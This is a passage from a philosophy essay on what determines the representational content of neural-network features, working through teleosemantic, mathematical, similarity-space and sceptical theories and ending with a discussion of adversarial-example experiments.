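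Paul Pietroski invented a case in which the two steps are even further apart. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation lets some of them detect red. These kimu enjoy detecting red, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's new state represents the absence of snorf. Pietroski finds this hard to believe, since a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. On Neander's theory, the state represents red. Shea agrees with Millikan if the kimu are very simple, and argues that our intuitions about the case come from imagining creatures with conscious experiences of red.

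Theories also differ in how specific they make the content. A frog that swallowed an infected fly might have died, and so might one that snapped while a crow stood nearby. Strictly, then, past success required uninfected food and no crow nearby. Critics say Millikan's theory includes both conditions in the content. Neander's doesn't, because frogs never responded to the absence of infection. Shea replies that causal explanations generalize over many events and don't list everything that could have gone wrong but didn't. But Shea accepts that nothing settles whether the content is "fly" or "flying nutritious object", or whether "fly" covers only one order of insects, and says R represents something "flyish".

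### What stands in for natural selection

Training is an obvious substitute for natural selection in neural networks, which do not reproduce. Engineers repeatedly give a network an input, measure how far its output is from the target, and change its weights slightly to reduce the error. A feature could get its function from how it helped reduce the error. This fits Shea's theory well, because learning from feedback is one of the processes that can make an outcome stable, and Dretske relied on learning too.

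It is less clear whether training is a form of selection. Natural selection needs competing variants, whereas training usually modifies a single network. Justin Garson has argued that selection can occur without copying, if some things outlast others because of their effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no agreement on how widely to extend the idea. Training can preserve the weights behind a useful feature because they keep the error low, so Garson's version seems sufficient for features. But a feature may also be a by-product, like the thumping of the heart. To look for by-products, researchers can remove a feature and check whether the network does worse at the task it was trained on.

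The function of an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is to help rebuild activations, not to detect anything in images or text. The corresponding direction in the original network can have its own function only if that network's training gave it one. A direction that the original network never used has no content under any of the four recipes.

It is also unclear whose goals matter. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) lists three possible sources of an AI system's functions without choosing between them: its designers' intentions, whatever counts as survival for the system itself, and the goals of the people and the AI taken together. The choice matters for unmatched features. Designers can intend a network to detect only what they can think of, so if every function came from their intentions, a feature could hardly acquire the function of detecting something for which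 nobody had a concept. Training can give it such a function, because all that matters in training is whether the feature reduces the error.

The timing of training may also matter. Penguins' ancestors used their forelimbs to fly, but flippers no longer have that function, so some philosophers derive functions only from recent selection. Developers commonly train a language model first to predict text and later to give answers that people prefer. If only recent training counts, a feature could change its content while responding to the same inputs as before.

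### A feature that responds to one kind of lamp

Suppose the network with the invented colour feature receives light through a camera with two colour channels. Light of 583 to 586 nanometres produces a certain ratio between the channels, and the feature fires at that ratio. Suppose also that in training, all the light in this band came from one kind of lamp. The feature's content might be the band, the lamp or the ratio.

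New inputs can separate these candidate contents. A laser at 584 nanometres will make the feature fire, which is a mistake only if the content is the lamp. A mixture of red and green light can produce the same ratio without containing any light in the band. If the feature fires in response to that mixture, it is correct only if the content is the ratio. A coloured filter over one of the lamps may stop the feature from firing, which is a mistake only if the content is the lamp.

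The content may depend on what the training rewarded. In one version, the network has to find the lamps so that a robot can replace them. In another, it has to pick out samples of light that match in colour, and a spectrometer, which measures wavelengths, checks its answers. The theories give these results:

| Theory | Reward for finding the lamp | Reward for matching colours |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | The lamp, if the network can keep learning new ways to detect it; otherwise undecided | The band, on the same condition; otherwise undecided between band and ratio |
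| Millikan | The lamp | The band |
| Neander | The band | The band |
| Shea | The lamp | The band |

On Millikan's theory, the robot is the consumer, and it succeeded only when there was a lamp to replace. On Shea's theory, the feature's correlation with the lamp explains this success directly, while its correlation with light in the band explains it only because the light came from the lamp. Neither theory requires the network to be able to tell the lamp from a laser, just as the frog doesn't have to be able to tell a fly from a pellet. On Neander's theory, the content would instead be a source of light in the band, because the kind of lamp affected the feature only through its light, and any other source of the same light would have made the feature fire.

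Dretske's 1986 condition poses a problem for networks. Developers often stop changing a network's weights when they release it, and after that it cannot learn new ways to detect anything by changing its weights. This problem is another form of Loewer's objection about death.

So a feature that appears to match no human concept may have familiar content. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate this feature would describe an unnamed, narrow band of light, but on Millikan's and Shea's theories it may represent a lamp. The same could be true of a feature whose strongest examples seem to have nothing in common, if they were all signs of one ordinary thing that training rewarded. On Neander's theory, many more features would represent things that people have no words for.

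A stop-sign detector that Cappelen and Dever imagine raises the same issue. They suggest that it actually responds to S, an immensely complicated property of photographs that human language may be unable to express. S and stop signs appeared together in the training pictures, but a few pieces of tape on a stop sign could leave a picture of it without S. If the detector doesn't respond to that picture, it has made a mistake only if its content is stop signs rather than S. S corresponds to the small, dark, moving thing in the frog example, so Neander's approach favours S as the content, while Millikan's and Shea's favour stop signs.

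These theories also bear on whether the colour feature is mistaken if noise makes it fire at 575 nanometres. Suppose training rewarded the network for naming yellow, and several features each covered part of the yellow range. On Millikan's theory, the feature represents yellow, because success required only that the light be yellow, so the firing is correct. On Shea's theory, it probably represents the narrower band. The frog has other mechanisms for catching other prey, and Shea argues that saying they all represent "object worth eating" would miss how each contributes. The same reasoning applies to features that divide yellow between them. On both theories, then, training and effects settle the content, although the theories differ on what it is.

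A harder case involves two engineers who train identical networks on the same pictures. One labels a picture "yes" after reading the model number on the lamp, and the other does so after measuring the wavelength. Since the lamp and the band always occurred together, the labels are the same, and if everything else is the same too, so are the finished networks. If content depends on the reason for the labels, one network's feature represents the lamp and the other's represents the band, but nobody could discover this by examining the networks. Teleosemanticists generally accept that physical duplicates can differ in what they represent. The drawback is that this difference does not help predict what the networks will do. Both will respond to a laser in the same way, and the difference in content affects only which of them is making a mistake.

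### When indeterminacy is harmless

In the case of the two engineers, one could also say that no fact determines whether either feature represents the lamp or the band. Whether that would be a problem depends on what we want content to explain.

Shea thinks we should judge a theory of content by how well the contents it assigns explain behaviour, not by our intuitions about frogs. "Something flyish" is precise enough to explain why R helps the frog catch food and why the frog goes hungry when it snaps at pellets. The words we use to state such contents are more precise than the contents themselves. This seems reasonable, and it weakens the argument that saying a state represents something is empty unless the state represents one thing and not another. To be capable of error, a state only has to exclude some things. R can definitely exclude pellets even if nothing settles whether it excludes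 flying beetles.

Some indeterminacy matters even less. Fodor objected that selection could not distinguish having three sides from having three angles, since every triangle has both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that if the two never differ in what they can cause, they may be a single property under two descriptions. A theory of what states refer to would then not need to separate them. The same answer can apply to the wavelength of light and the energy of its photons.

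The choice between the lamp and the band matters if someone uses the network near lasers. An engineer may then need to know whether a firing was a false alarm, and the answer depends on which of the two the feature represents. More varied training could settle this. Shea describes a system in animals that tracks roughly how many things are in a group. Its states also correlate with the things' total surface area, but animals have learned to choose the larger number across many kinds of object, and only number explains their success in every case. Similarly, training that included lasers and rewarded the network for ignoring them would separate the lamp from the band. If this is right, varied training tends to make a feature's content more determinate, whether or not anyone has a word for it.

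### Externalism without human assumptions

Cappelen and Dever argue that the content of an AI system depends largely on its history and surroundings, and they think researchers often look for it in the wrong place. A banknote's value similarly depends on how people use it, so studying its threads under a microscope would not explain why it is valuable. They also argue that the complexity of an AI system's calculations is no reason to think it has no content, or that its content must be alien.

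But existing externalist theories assume a good deal about human beings. According to Saul Kripke, a name gets its reference when someone first gives it to a person or thing. Other people then pick up the name, intending to use it for the same person or thing, so a later speaker can refer to someone they know almost nothing about. A network that scores loan applications doesn't name anything and has no such intentions. Cappelen and Dever therefore look for a more general version of Kripke's theory that leaves out the initial naming and the intentions but keeps an event that ties an expression to a property. In a network, training can be that event. Their imaginary system, SmartCredit, represents people as high risk because it was trained on cases labeled high or low risk and scored better when its outputs matched the labels.

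The details of how training fixes content can change what the content is. Suppose a programmer, Pat, labels thousands of past borrowers and mistakenly marks three reliable ones, A, B and C, as high risk. The content is "high risk, or one of A, B and C" if it is the property that the cases with that label share, but "high risk" if it is the property Pat meant to mark.

The way the theory measures success matters too. If a network gives probability p to a borrower's being high risk, and the borrower is in fact high risk, two common measures of its error are:

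Brier score: (1 − p)²

Log-loss: −log p

If p falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the Brier score rises by less than 2%, from 0.980 to 0.998. Log-loss in base 10 rises by 50%, from 2 to 3, so it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Cappelen and Dever imagine that SmartCredit often makes confident mistakes about people who speculate in bitcoin. If SmartCredit represents the simplest property that scores well against the labels, that property might be "high risk" under the Brier score and "a bitcoin speculator, or a high-risk person who isn't one" under log-loss.

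To choose between such versions, they suggest picking the theory that gives the system's interpreters the most knowledge. This makes content depend on labellers again, which the account was supposed to avoid. People learn little from being told that a condition holds if they cannot grasp the condition, so the principle will tend to favour contents for which they already have concepts. The choice may also depend on how many speculators apply for loans and whether the bank lends to them, so a change in the bank's policy could change what SmartCredit represents even if the network and its training stay the same. Someone who wants unmatched features to have content independently of labellers could accept the general version of Kripke's theory and reject this way of choosing its details.

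The theory also explains less about features than about outputs, because SmartCredit's outputs have labels to match and the neurons in its middle layers don't. Cappelen and Dever leave the content of such internal states for later work. The recipes based on use or response are more helpful for features because they don't require labels.

### The pet rock

If theories of content can depart from the human case, there must be a limit on how far. Cappelen and Dever illustrate this with Alex, who believes a pet rock is saying that it is snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions and takes part in no conventions. Alex answers that rocks get their content differently from people, and that this rock means that it is snowing because it has a cluster of quartz crystals on its upper left.

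Alex's answer fails because it does not explain how the position of some crystals could produce content. Cappelen and Dever compare this with claiming that a society without money is in recession. Because a recession is a slowdown in economic growth, a decline in bartering might count as one there, but everyone needing a haircut could not. Similarly, if content is a matter of truth conditions, the facts meant to fix it must distinguish the conditions in which a state is true from those in which it is false.

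A theory on which a feature represents yellow because it is number 584 in a list fails this test. The four recipes do better because each distinguishes correct firings from mistaken ones. A list of the inputs that now activate the feature does not make this distinction, because it would count every firing as correct.

The test does not require the resulting content to be familiar. Cappelen and Dever note that an ordinary way of fixing content could produce alien content, and that an alien way could produce ordinary content. Neander's theory already produces alien content if S is as hard to express as they suggest. The test is less helpful for systems whose contents may not have truth conditions. For those, they propose asking what role content plays in explaining and assessing what a system does, and whether anything in these systems could play a similar role.

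### Applying the theories to language models

Williams and colleagues recommend using theories of this kind to decide what features in language models represent. On their account, a representation has the function of carrying information about something outside the system and so producing appropriate behaviour, which means that showing a model's activations contain the information is not enough. Researchers had trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and some described this as finding the model's beliefs. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected in 2024 that the model must also use the information. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then intervened on the activations to test whether they affected the model's outputs in the right way. In 2025, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four requirements for a belief-like state, each a matter of degree.

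Other researchers try to distinguish between candidate contents. Williams and colleagues describe a 2023 paper by Harding, who turned philosophical criteria for content into advice on choosing classifiers and interventions. Harding argues that one method, which repeatedly removes whatever a classifier can use to detect a property, cannot distinguish the proposed content from others it is confounded with. For example, if the lamp and the band always occur together in the test data, removing the information about one will probably remove the information about the other. In 2026, Williams instead applied theories on which a group of internal states represents something because the relations between the states mirror relations in the world.

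Neander's theory is harder to extend to language models because it covers only sensory and perceptual states. Millikan points out that tomorrow has never caused anyone to think about tomorrow, and a language model's feature for tomorrow would raise the same difficulty.

The problem of near and distant causes also takes a new form in language models. Williams and colleagues ask whether these models represent things in the world or only patterns in how people use words. Suppose a feature fires on text about Paris in a model trained only to predict the next word. The feature's correlation with certain patterns of words seems to explain the model's success directly, while its correlation with the city explains that success only because people write about Paris in those ways. By Shea's recipe, the feature would then represent something about text. If later training rewards the model for giving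 visitors correct directions, the city itself helps explain the model's success, and the same feature may come to represent Paris.

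## Stating content by mathematics or by position in a space

Training and use may determine what a feature represents without giving anyone the words to state it. A labeller would still have to complete the sentence "this firing is correct if and only if...". Philosophers have proposed several ways to complete it when no existing concept fits. Christopher Peacocke lists possible arrangements of the space around a perceiver, Frances Egan specifies the mathematical function that a system computes, and Paul Churchland locates a state in a space of similarities.

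### Ways of filling the space around a perceiver

Peacocke's method starts with a set of axes centred on the perceiver's body. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the theorist takes each point in the scene that the perceiver can just tell apart from its neighbours and records whether there is a surface there and, if so, its orientation, solidity, hue, brightness and saturation. The content of the experience, which Peacocke calls scenario content, is the set of all ways of filling the space around the perceiver that fit this record.

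A scenario is correct or mistaken only relative to a place and time, just as "I am happy" is true or false only when someone says it. The experience is correct if the space around the perceiver at that place and time is filled in one of the ways in the set. The theorist needs concepts of hue and orientation to describe the set, but the perceiver doesn't need them to have the experience. The set can also capture how sharp the experience is. In *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception*, Beck (2023) gives the example of people who take off their glasses, whose blurred experience is compatible with more arrangements of the scene, so the set grows.

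Scenario content doesn't capture the difference between seeing a figure as a tilted square and seeing it as an upright diamond, because the same surfaces are in the same places either way. Peacocke therefore adds a second layer of nonconceptual content, which includes the symmetries that distinguish the two experiences. Michael Tye suggests instead that both experiences represent the figure as square, and that they differ because one also represents it as tilted and the other as upright.

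This gap may be easier to fill for network features, because researchers can test them on many figures. Suppose one feature detects symmetry about lines through the midpoints of opposite sides, and another detects symmetry about lines through opposite corners. Both fire for the tilted square, so that figure alone cannot distinguish them. But only the midpoint feature fires for a long rectangle, and only the corner feature fires for a squashed diamond, so the two features have different correctness conditions.

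Scenario content is content, not just a description of the vehicle, because it divides possible scenes into those that would make the experience correct and those that would not. But the method only provides a way to state this division and does not explain it. For the invented colour feature, a theorist could list the scenes that contain light of 570 to 590 nanometres or only those with light of 583 to 586, and the method gives no reason to prefer either list. With a human experience, the theorist can choose by how things look to the perceiver, but the choice for a feature has to be based on something else, such as its training.

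The method also suits some features better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it doesn't fit tacit knowledge of grammar, which is not about surfaces in space. The method would be just as hard to apply to a language model's feature for overturned expectations.

### Magnitudes without units

Someone reaching for a cup sees how far away it is, and their hand stops in about the right place. They don't usually see the distance in inches or centimetres. Peacocke calls this kind of content unit-free and argues that perception represents magnitudes such as distance, duration and brightness in an analog way.

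Peacocke's recent test for analog content is whether people can recognize a magnitude just by perceiving it. They can recognize three vertical strokes at a glance, so their perception of three strokes has digital content. They cannot tell 29 strokes from 28 without counting, so their perception of 29 is analog. He holds that people perceive precise magnitudes even when they cannot recognize them precisely.

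Beck objects that recognition is a matter of degree. Given enough trials, people should be able to distinguish 28 strokes from 29 slightly better than chance, and any threshold for counting this as recognition would be arbitrary. Beck therefore looks at how recognition changes as a magnitude increases. If recognition gets worse gradually, as it does for length and for numbers above three, the content is analog. If it stays about the same, as it does from one to three items, or changes suddenly, as it does at the border between red and orange in a rainbow, the content is digital.

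The gradual decline often follows Weber's law, under which the ability to tell two magnitudes apart depends on their ratio. A 4-inch line is as easy to tell from a 5-inch line as a 40-inch line is from a 50-inch one. Beck suggests that sets of scenarios can capture this too. The content of seeing seven strokes might include scenes with five to nine strokes, and the content of seeing 27 might include scenes with 20 to 34. On this proposal the content is less precise than Peacocke thinks, but a theorist can still state exactly how imprecise it is, and it may be precise enough to guide a hand to a cup.

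Beck also argues that perception has these contents because it has analog vehicles, which are internal magnitudes that rise and fall with the magnitudes they represent. Suppose some neurons fire about 40 times a second when someone sees a 40-inch line, but noise sometimes makes it 39 or 41. The person will then confuse 40 inches with 39 much more often than with 20. A binary code would cause different mistakes. In binary, 40 is 101000 and 32 is 100000, so changing one digit turns 40 into 32, but turning it into 39 (100111) takes four changes. People make the mistakes we would expect from firing rates, which is evidence that the vehicle is analog. The claim that the content is analog, by contrast, describes a pattern in what people can recognize.

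An unfamiliar vehicle can make ordinary content look exotic. In *The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers*, Clarke and Beck discuss an ability to compare quantities without counting. In one experiment, six-month-old infants who had grown used to 8 dots noticed a change to 16 but not to 12. In another, newborns who had heard a certain number of sounds responded differently to pictures with a matching number of items. Because this ability is so imprecise, some critics say it represents "numerosities" or something else that only resembles numbers. Clarke and Beck reply that it represents ordinary numbers in an imprecise way. Similarly, taste plausibly represents sodium chloride, but as salty rather than as a compound of sodium and chlorine.

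A network feature that no word fits may likewise represent an ordinary quantity in an unfamiliar way. For example, if a feature's activation rises steadily with distance, a labeller who looks for a category among the examples that activate it most strongly may find no better label than "far away". That label would misdescribe the feature, which represents many distances. The same could be true of the curved families of features that researchers have found in language models.

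### The function a system computes

Egan (2013), in *How to think about mental content*, separates the function that a system computes from what theorists say the system represents in the world. In Marr's theory of vision, an early stage of processing takes in the brightness at each point of an image and computes this function:

∇²(G ∗ I)

Here I is the brightness across the image, and G ∗ I is a blurred version of it, in which each point is a weighted average of the points around it. The Laplacian, ∇², measures how quickly the slope of the brightness is changing. The result changes sign where the brightness changes most sharply, and these sign changes are the zero-crossings that the mechanism finds.

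For Egan, the inputs to this process represent the numbers that go into the function, and the outputs represent its values. This is their mathematical content. It includes nothing about light, so it would be the same if an identical mechanism were part of an ear. Egan's other example is Shadmehr and Wise's theory of reaching, in which the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's. If the hand is at (2, 1) and the target is at (5, 5), the hand has to move by (3, 4). A sailor who knows where the ship and some buried treasure are relative to the home port could use the same subtraction to set a course.

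Theorists also say that Marr's mechanism represents edges. Egan calls this cognitive content and considers it a gloss, an informal description that connects the computation to the ability the theorist wants to explain. Theorists choose a particular gloss partly for convenience. Egan thinks looking for the one correct content of the frog's signal is "something of a fool's errand". In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan says that the choice between "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing" may depend on whether the theorist is explaining the frog's role in its environment, its survival or how it catches prey. If so, Millikan and Neander are not disagreeing about a fact.

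Egan illustrates this with two physically identical visual mechanisms on different planets. The one on Earth responds to edges, while its twin responds to shadows because light behaves differently on the other planet. A textbook for both planets could describe both mechanisms as representing "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. Readers on Earth would find the book less convenient, but "edgedow" is as scientifically respectable as "edge". On this view, a feature that matches no human concept has mathematical content like any other feature and lacks only a gloss that people find useful.

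Egan's account also allows a kind of mistake that doesn't depend on a gloss. Suppose the colour feature computes a function that is zero outside the range from 583 to 586 nanometres. If noise makes the feature fire at 575, it has produced the wrong value. Whether this mathematical mistake is also a mistake about colour depends on the task theorists are trying to explain. If the task is to detect yellow, they can describe the firing as correct about the light, even though the calculation went wrong.

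Mathematical content is probably content only in a technical sense. Egan wrote in 2013 that even this content is ascribed for pragmatic reasons, because theorists prefer to describe mechanisms with functions they already understand. The later summary denies that any content is essential to a mental state and says there is "little point in asking whether the structures really represent specific vectors". The mathematics is useful because it describes how the system's internal states cause one another, so it is mainly a description of the vehicle.

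Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, argues that even the function a system computes may be undetermined. Consider a circuit whose output voltage is high when at least one of its two input voltages is high. If high means "true", the output is true when either input is true, so the circuit computes OR. If low means "true", the output is true only when both inputs are, so the same circuit computes AND. Shagrir describes two ways of connecting this circuit to a mechanical arm, one in which OR explains the arm's movements and one in which AND does. He thinks the difference depends on what the voltages represent, such as pressure on the left or right of the arm's gripping surface. If he is right, we need to know what the states represent in the world before we can say what function they compute. Facchin (2024), in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, also argues that mathematical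 contents fail to meet standard requirements for a theory of content, including determinacy.

This problem is less serious for artificial networks, because engineers have decided which physical states of the computer stand for which numbers. We can therefore say exactly what function a feature computes. But we can do this for any direction in activation space, including directions the network never uses, so computing a function isn't enough to make a feature represent anything outside the network.

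Other critics accept part of Egan's account. Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, welcomes mathematical content but denies that cognitive content is only a gloss. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, point out that neuroscientists identify vehicles by looking for signals that correlate with something the experimenter varies. If so, researchers rely on assumptions about content to decide what the vehicles are. This objection has less force for sparse autoencoders, which pick out candidate features before anyone labels them.

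### Position in a similarity space

Churchland proposed that the content of a state depends on its position relative to other states. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, discuss his example of a space for faces. Each dimension corresponds to a property that affects how alike two faces look, such as nose width, and similar faces are close together. Churchland drew the space with three dimensions but thought the real one probably had at least twenty. An unnamed face has as exact a position as any other, so the proposal seems well suited to features without labels.

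Fodor and Lepore object that a position in a space has content only if the space's dimensions do. If we replace the dimension for nose width with one for the weight of the face's owner, faces that are close together in the space will no longer look alike. Churchland therefore needs to explain what gives each dimension its content. He could say that a dimension represents redness because red things cause changes along it. Fodor and Lepore ask why a representation of dogs couldn't then get its content from dogs in the same way, without any space.

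They also ask how to compare spaces with different dimensions. Suppose one person thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. Only the first person's space has a dimension for distance from Guadalajara. Churchland's proposal doesn't determine how similar their concepts of Nebraska are.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, reply that we can compare the distances between points without matching the dimensions. They give two networks the same m inputs and record the activations in each network's hidden layer. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the activations that input i produces in the two networks, they calculate two distances for every pair of inputs:

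‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ and ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖

This gives two lists of m(m − 1)/2 distances. The correlation between the lists measures how similar the two spaces are. It is high if inputs that are far apart in one network also tend to be far apart in the other. The networks can have different numbers of units, and rotating, reflecting or uniformly enlarging one of the spaces does not change the correlation.

Laakso and Cottrell tested this on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Some networks received measurements of the light from each sample as 12 decimal numbers, some as 96 binary digits, and some with each measurement spread over five units. A fourth group received only the sample's number in a list arranged by colour. There were five networks for each encoding, all with three hidden units. Correlations were all above 0.87 between networks with the same encoding,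 and above 0.8 between networks that received the measurements in different forms. Correlations between networks that received measurements and those that received list numbers were somewhat lower.

In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task. Among those with three to ten that received the measurements, the average correlation between networks was 0.934. The correlation between their hidden layers and the inputs was only 0.232, so the networks had not simply copied the arrangement of the inputs. But learning the same five categories did not always produce the same space. The correlation between these networks and ones that received list numbers was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell thought was probably due to shorter training.

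These results show that researchers can compare spaces with different numbers of dimensions. Fodor and Lepore reply that these are the wrong spaces to compare. The dimensions of a network's activation space are the activities of its units, whereas the dimensions of Churchland's space for faces are properties such as nose width, so similar patterns of activity might not have similar contents. To show how contents can differ, Fodor and Lepore imagine two people who agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. The two people's concepts of a rock seem quite different even though they match on three dimensions.

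This example is a good objection to comparing only the dimensions that two people share. It is less effective against Laakso and Cottrell, who measure distances across the whole space. If rocks were close to animals in one person's space but not the other's, many distances would differ and the correlation would fall.

A more serious problem is that their method requires a way to match the points in one network to the points in the other. Laakso and Cottrell match them by the colour samples that produced them. Suppose that red, yellow, green and blue are at the four corners of a square, in that order. If each colour moves round to the next corner, the distances between the colours stay the same. The distances alone therefore do not determine which corner represents red. That has to depend on something else, such as the causes of each state or its role in the network's training.

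Position can still help narrow down the content of an unmatched feature if we know what the features around it represent, but it doesn't give exact correctness conditions. Fodor and Lepore point out that being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but a comatose person is still alive. Similarly, the colour feature may be very close to a feature for yellow, but this doesn't settle whether it should fire at 575 nanometres. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues also warn that comparing systems by their patterns of similarity can lead to wrong conclusions about how those systems work.

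### Does a formula supply the missing concept?

All these methods use concepts people already have, such as hue, subtraction and distance, so it might seem that any feature we can describe this way was never beyond human concepts. That is true of the invented colour feature, because a physicist can easily think about light of 583 to 586 nanometres. The same reasoning would seem to apply to a formula with a billion terms, since each step uses only simple arithmetic.

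Someone can understand every step of a calculation without having a concept of what it calculates. Suppose a child who can add and multiply follows written instructions for applying Marr's filter to a grid of numbers. The child could get every answer right without any idea of a rate of change, and so without being able to use that idea to think about a hill that suddenly gets steeper. The child may have the concept if that requires only sorting, because the instructions make it possible to sort the points correctly, but not if it requires free recombination.

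A description gives people a concept for a feature when it connects the feature to something they can already think with. Egan values mathematical descriptions because they often do this. If a feature with a very long formula turned out to subtract one vector from another, a human concept would fit what it computes. If researchers found nothing simpler than the formula, they would have shown that people can specify the feature, but not that people have a concept for it.

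A long formula doesn't show that the feature's content is beyond human concepts either. If the network that learned to find lamps had a more complicated camera, the formula for when its feature fires might fill many pages, but on Millikan's and Shea's theories the content could still be the lamp.

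## The view that unmatched features represent nothing in the world

We can ask what fixes a feature's content only if the feature has content. A sceptic can accept that an unmatched feature fires reliably and affects what the network does, but deny that its firings are about anything or could be mistaken. If the sceptic is right, labellers cannot say what the feature represents because it represents nothing, not because they lack a concept for it.

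### Content that is only "as if"

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle distinguishes real mental states from those we ascribe as a figure of speech. Someone who says a dry lawn is thirsty means only that it is as if the lawn wanted water. Searle thinks much talk of unconscious processing in the brain is also figurative. For example, when people turn their heads, a reflex moves their eyes the other way, which keeps the image on the retina steady. Searle thinks this reflex is only a mechanism, even though it is as if the brain were following a rule.

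Searle argues that a mental state always represents things under some aspects and not others. A person may want water without wanting H₂O, even though they are the same substance. He thinks no facts about neurons or behaviour could settle which one the person wants, and concludes that an unconscious state can have this kind of content only if it could become conscious. On this view, if a network is not conscious, its features have no such content.

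McDowell reaches a similar view in *The Content of Perceptual Experience* (1994). He holds that the frog itself sees the fly, and that its eye tells its brain something only metaphorically, because no part of the brain understands anything. But he thinks the metaphor helps explain how the frog can see.

Both arguments apply to a feature labelled "dog" as much as to an unmatched one, so neither depends on the lack of a human concept. Searle also assumes that content must include an aspect, but a feature may need only correctness conditions to have content.

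Vision science gives a reason to take subpersonal content more literally. A photograph of a dent often looks like a bump when turned upside down. The usual explanation is that the visual system treats light as coming from above, and so represents the surface as curving outwards. A complete description of the neurons would predict how they fire, but they work normally for both a real bump and the upside-down dent. To explain why people get one right and the other wrong, we have to compare what the visual system represents with the actual surface. Calling Searle's lawn thirsty, by contrast, explains nothing that its dryness doesn't. If ascribing content to a feature explains a network's successes and failures as it does for vision, the lawn example isn't enough to show that the content is only "as if".

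### Sensors that report what matters to the body

In *Of sensory systems and the "aboutness" of mental states*, Akins (1996) uses evidence from neurobiology to challenge the idea that the senses describe objective properties of the world. She calls some senses "narcissistic" because the information they provide depends on the organism's own interests.

Her main example is the skin's sense of temperature, which measures temperature poorly. Tepid water feels colder to a hand that has been in warm water than to one that has been in cold water. Areas of skin with different numbers of receptors respond differently to the same temperature. A receptor also fires fastest at one temperature and more slowly on either side, so the same steady rate can correspond to two different temperatures. But the system is much better suited to detecting danger to the skin, which matters more to the body than an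 exact temperature.

An unmatched feature could work the same way. Suppose a network controls the vents in a greenhouse, and one of its features fires in strong winds, in heavy rain and on still nights just before a frost. Open vents would harm the plants in all these conditions, but someone who studied only the weather records might find nothing that the conditions share. If the owner replaced the plants with hardier ones and retrained the network, the feature might stop firing before a frost.

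This feature tracks no property of the weather alone, but it can still be wrong, for instance if it fires on a mild, calm night. It plausibly represents a relation between the weather and the plants, much as a beaver's splash represents danger on Millikan's theory. Akins's argument is therefore a reason to look for a different kind of content, but not to conclude that there is none.

The sceptic has a better case when a feature serves only a purpose internal to the network. Suppose a feature only keeps the activations in later layers from growing too large. It may respond selectively to certain inputs because those inputs tend to produce large activations. Such a feature could be essential to the network even if there is nothing outside the network for it to represent accurately or inaccurately.

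### Burge's constancy requirement

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge accepts that vision represents the world but thinks philosophers ascribe representation too freely. He would say that Dretske's magnetic bacteria register the magnetic field. He sees no need to add that they represent anything, because their response and its usefulness already explain their behavior.

For Burge, perceptual representation begins with constancy, the ability to perceive a property as the same while its effects on the senses change. The amount of light that a surface sends to the eye is roughly

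L = E × R

Here E is the light falling on the surface and R is the fraction the surface reflects. White paper that reflects 80% of 100 units sends 80 units to the eye. Dark grey paper that reflects 20% of 400 units also sends 80. A cell that responds only to L cannot distinguish them, but people can usually see that one sheet is white and the other grey, because their visual systems separate the effect of the paper from the effect of the lighting.

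By this standard, the invented colour feature only registers light, because it fires for any light in its band that reaches the camera. A feature that responds to dogs' heads from many angles and in different lighting comes closer to representing something. Researchers could test an unmatched feature without labelling it by photographing the same objects under different lamps and from different distances, then checking whether the feature keeps responding to the same ones. Passing this test might not satisfy Burge, because a simple filter can also remove some of the effects of lighting. Burge's requirement is about perception, so it doesn't settle what a language model's features represent.

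Burge also objects to theories that derive content from usefulness. An animal may benefit from an alarm that usually goes off when there is no danger, so usefulness is not the same as accuracy. But Millikan's theory allows for this, because a false alarm is still a mistake even when fleeing every time is a good policy.

Burge's standard is a good reason to be cautious about features close to the input, which may merely respond to light or letters. It is less convincing as a requirement for all content. If the robot from the earlier example goes to replace a lamp and finds a laser, a false signal explains its mistake, whether or not its camera has anything like constancy.

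### Learning from images that look mislabelled

Adversarial examples are the best-studied case of networks responding to patterns that people do not notice. Räz suggests that the network may fail to represent anything in these cases, although he allows that they may instead involve useful patterns or artefacts. If the networks are responding to noise, adversarial examples give sceptics a good example of a reliable response to nothing in the world.

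Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether the patterns are noise. Their "features" are functions f that assign a number to each image x, so they are patterns in the input, not variables inside a network. If there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a pattern is useful when it tends to agree with the correct class:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

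E is the average over images. The pattern is also "non-robust", or fragile, if someone can reverse this agreement by making the worst possible small change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] < 0

These definitions don't mention people, so a fragile pattern is not necessarily one that people cannot understand.

For the main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They might take a picture of a dog, alter it very slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and then label it "cat". A person would still see a dog and think the label was wrong. The researchers trained a new network on only images like this and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

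When Ilyas and colleagues chose the new labels at random, the network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. They also tried changing the labels by a fixed rule, under which, for example, every dog might be labeled a cat. A network that relied on what people can see would then call new dogs cats and get almost everything wrong, but theirs got 43.7% right. On a set of larger photographs, the network got 87.9% right with random labels and 64.4% with the fixed rule, compared with 96.6% after ordinary training.

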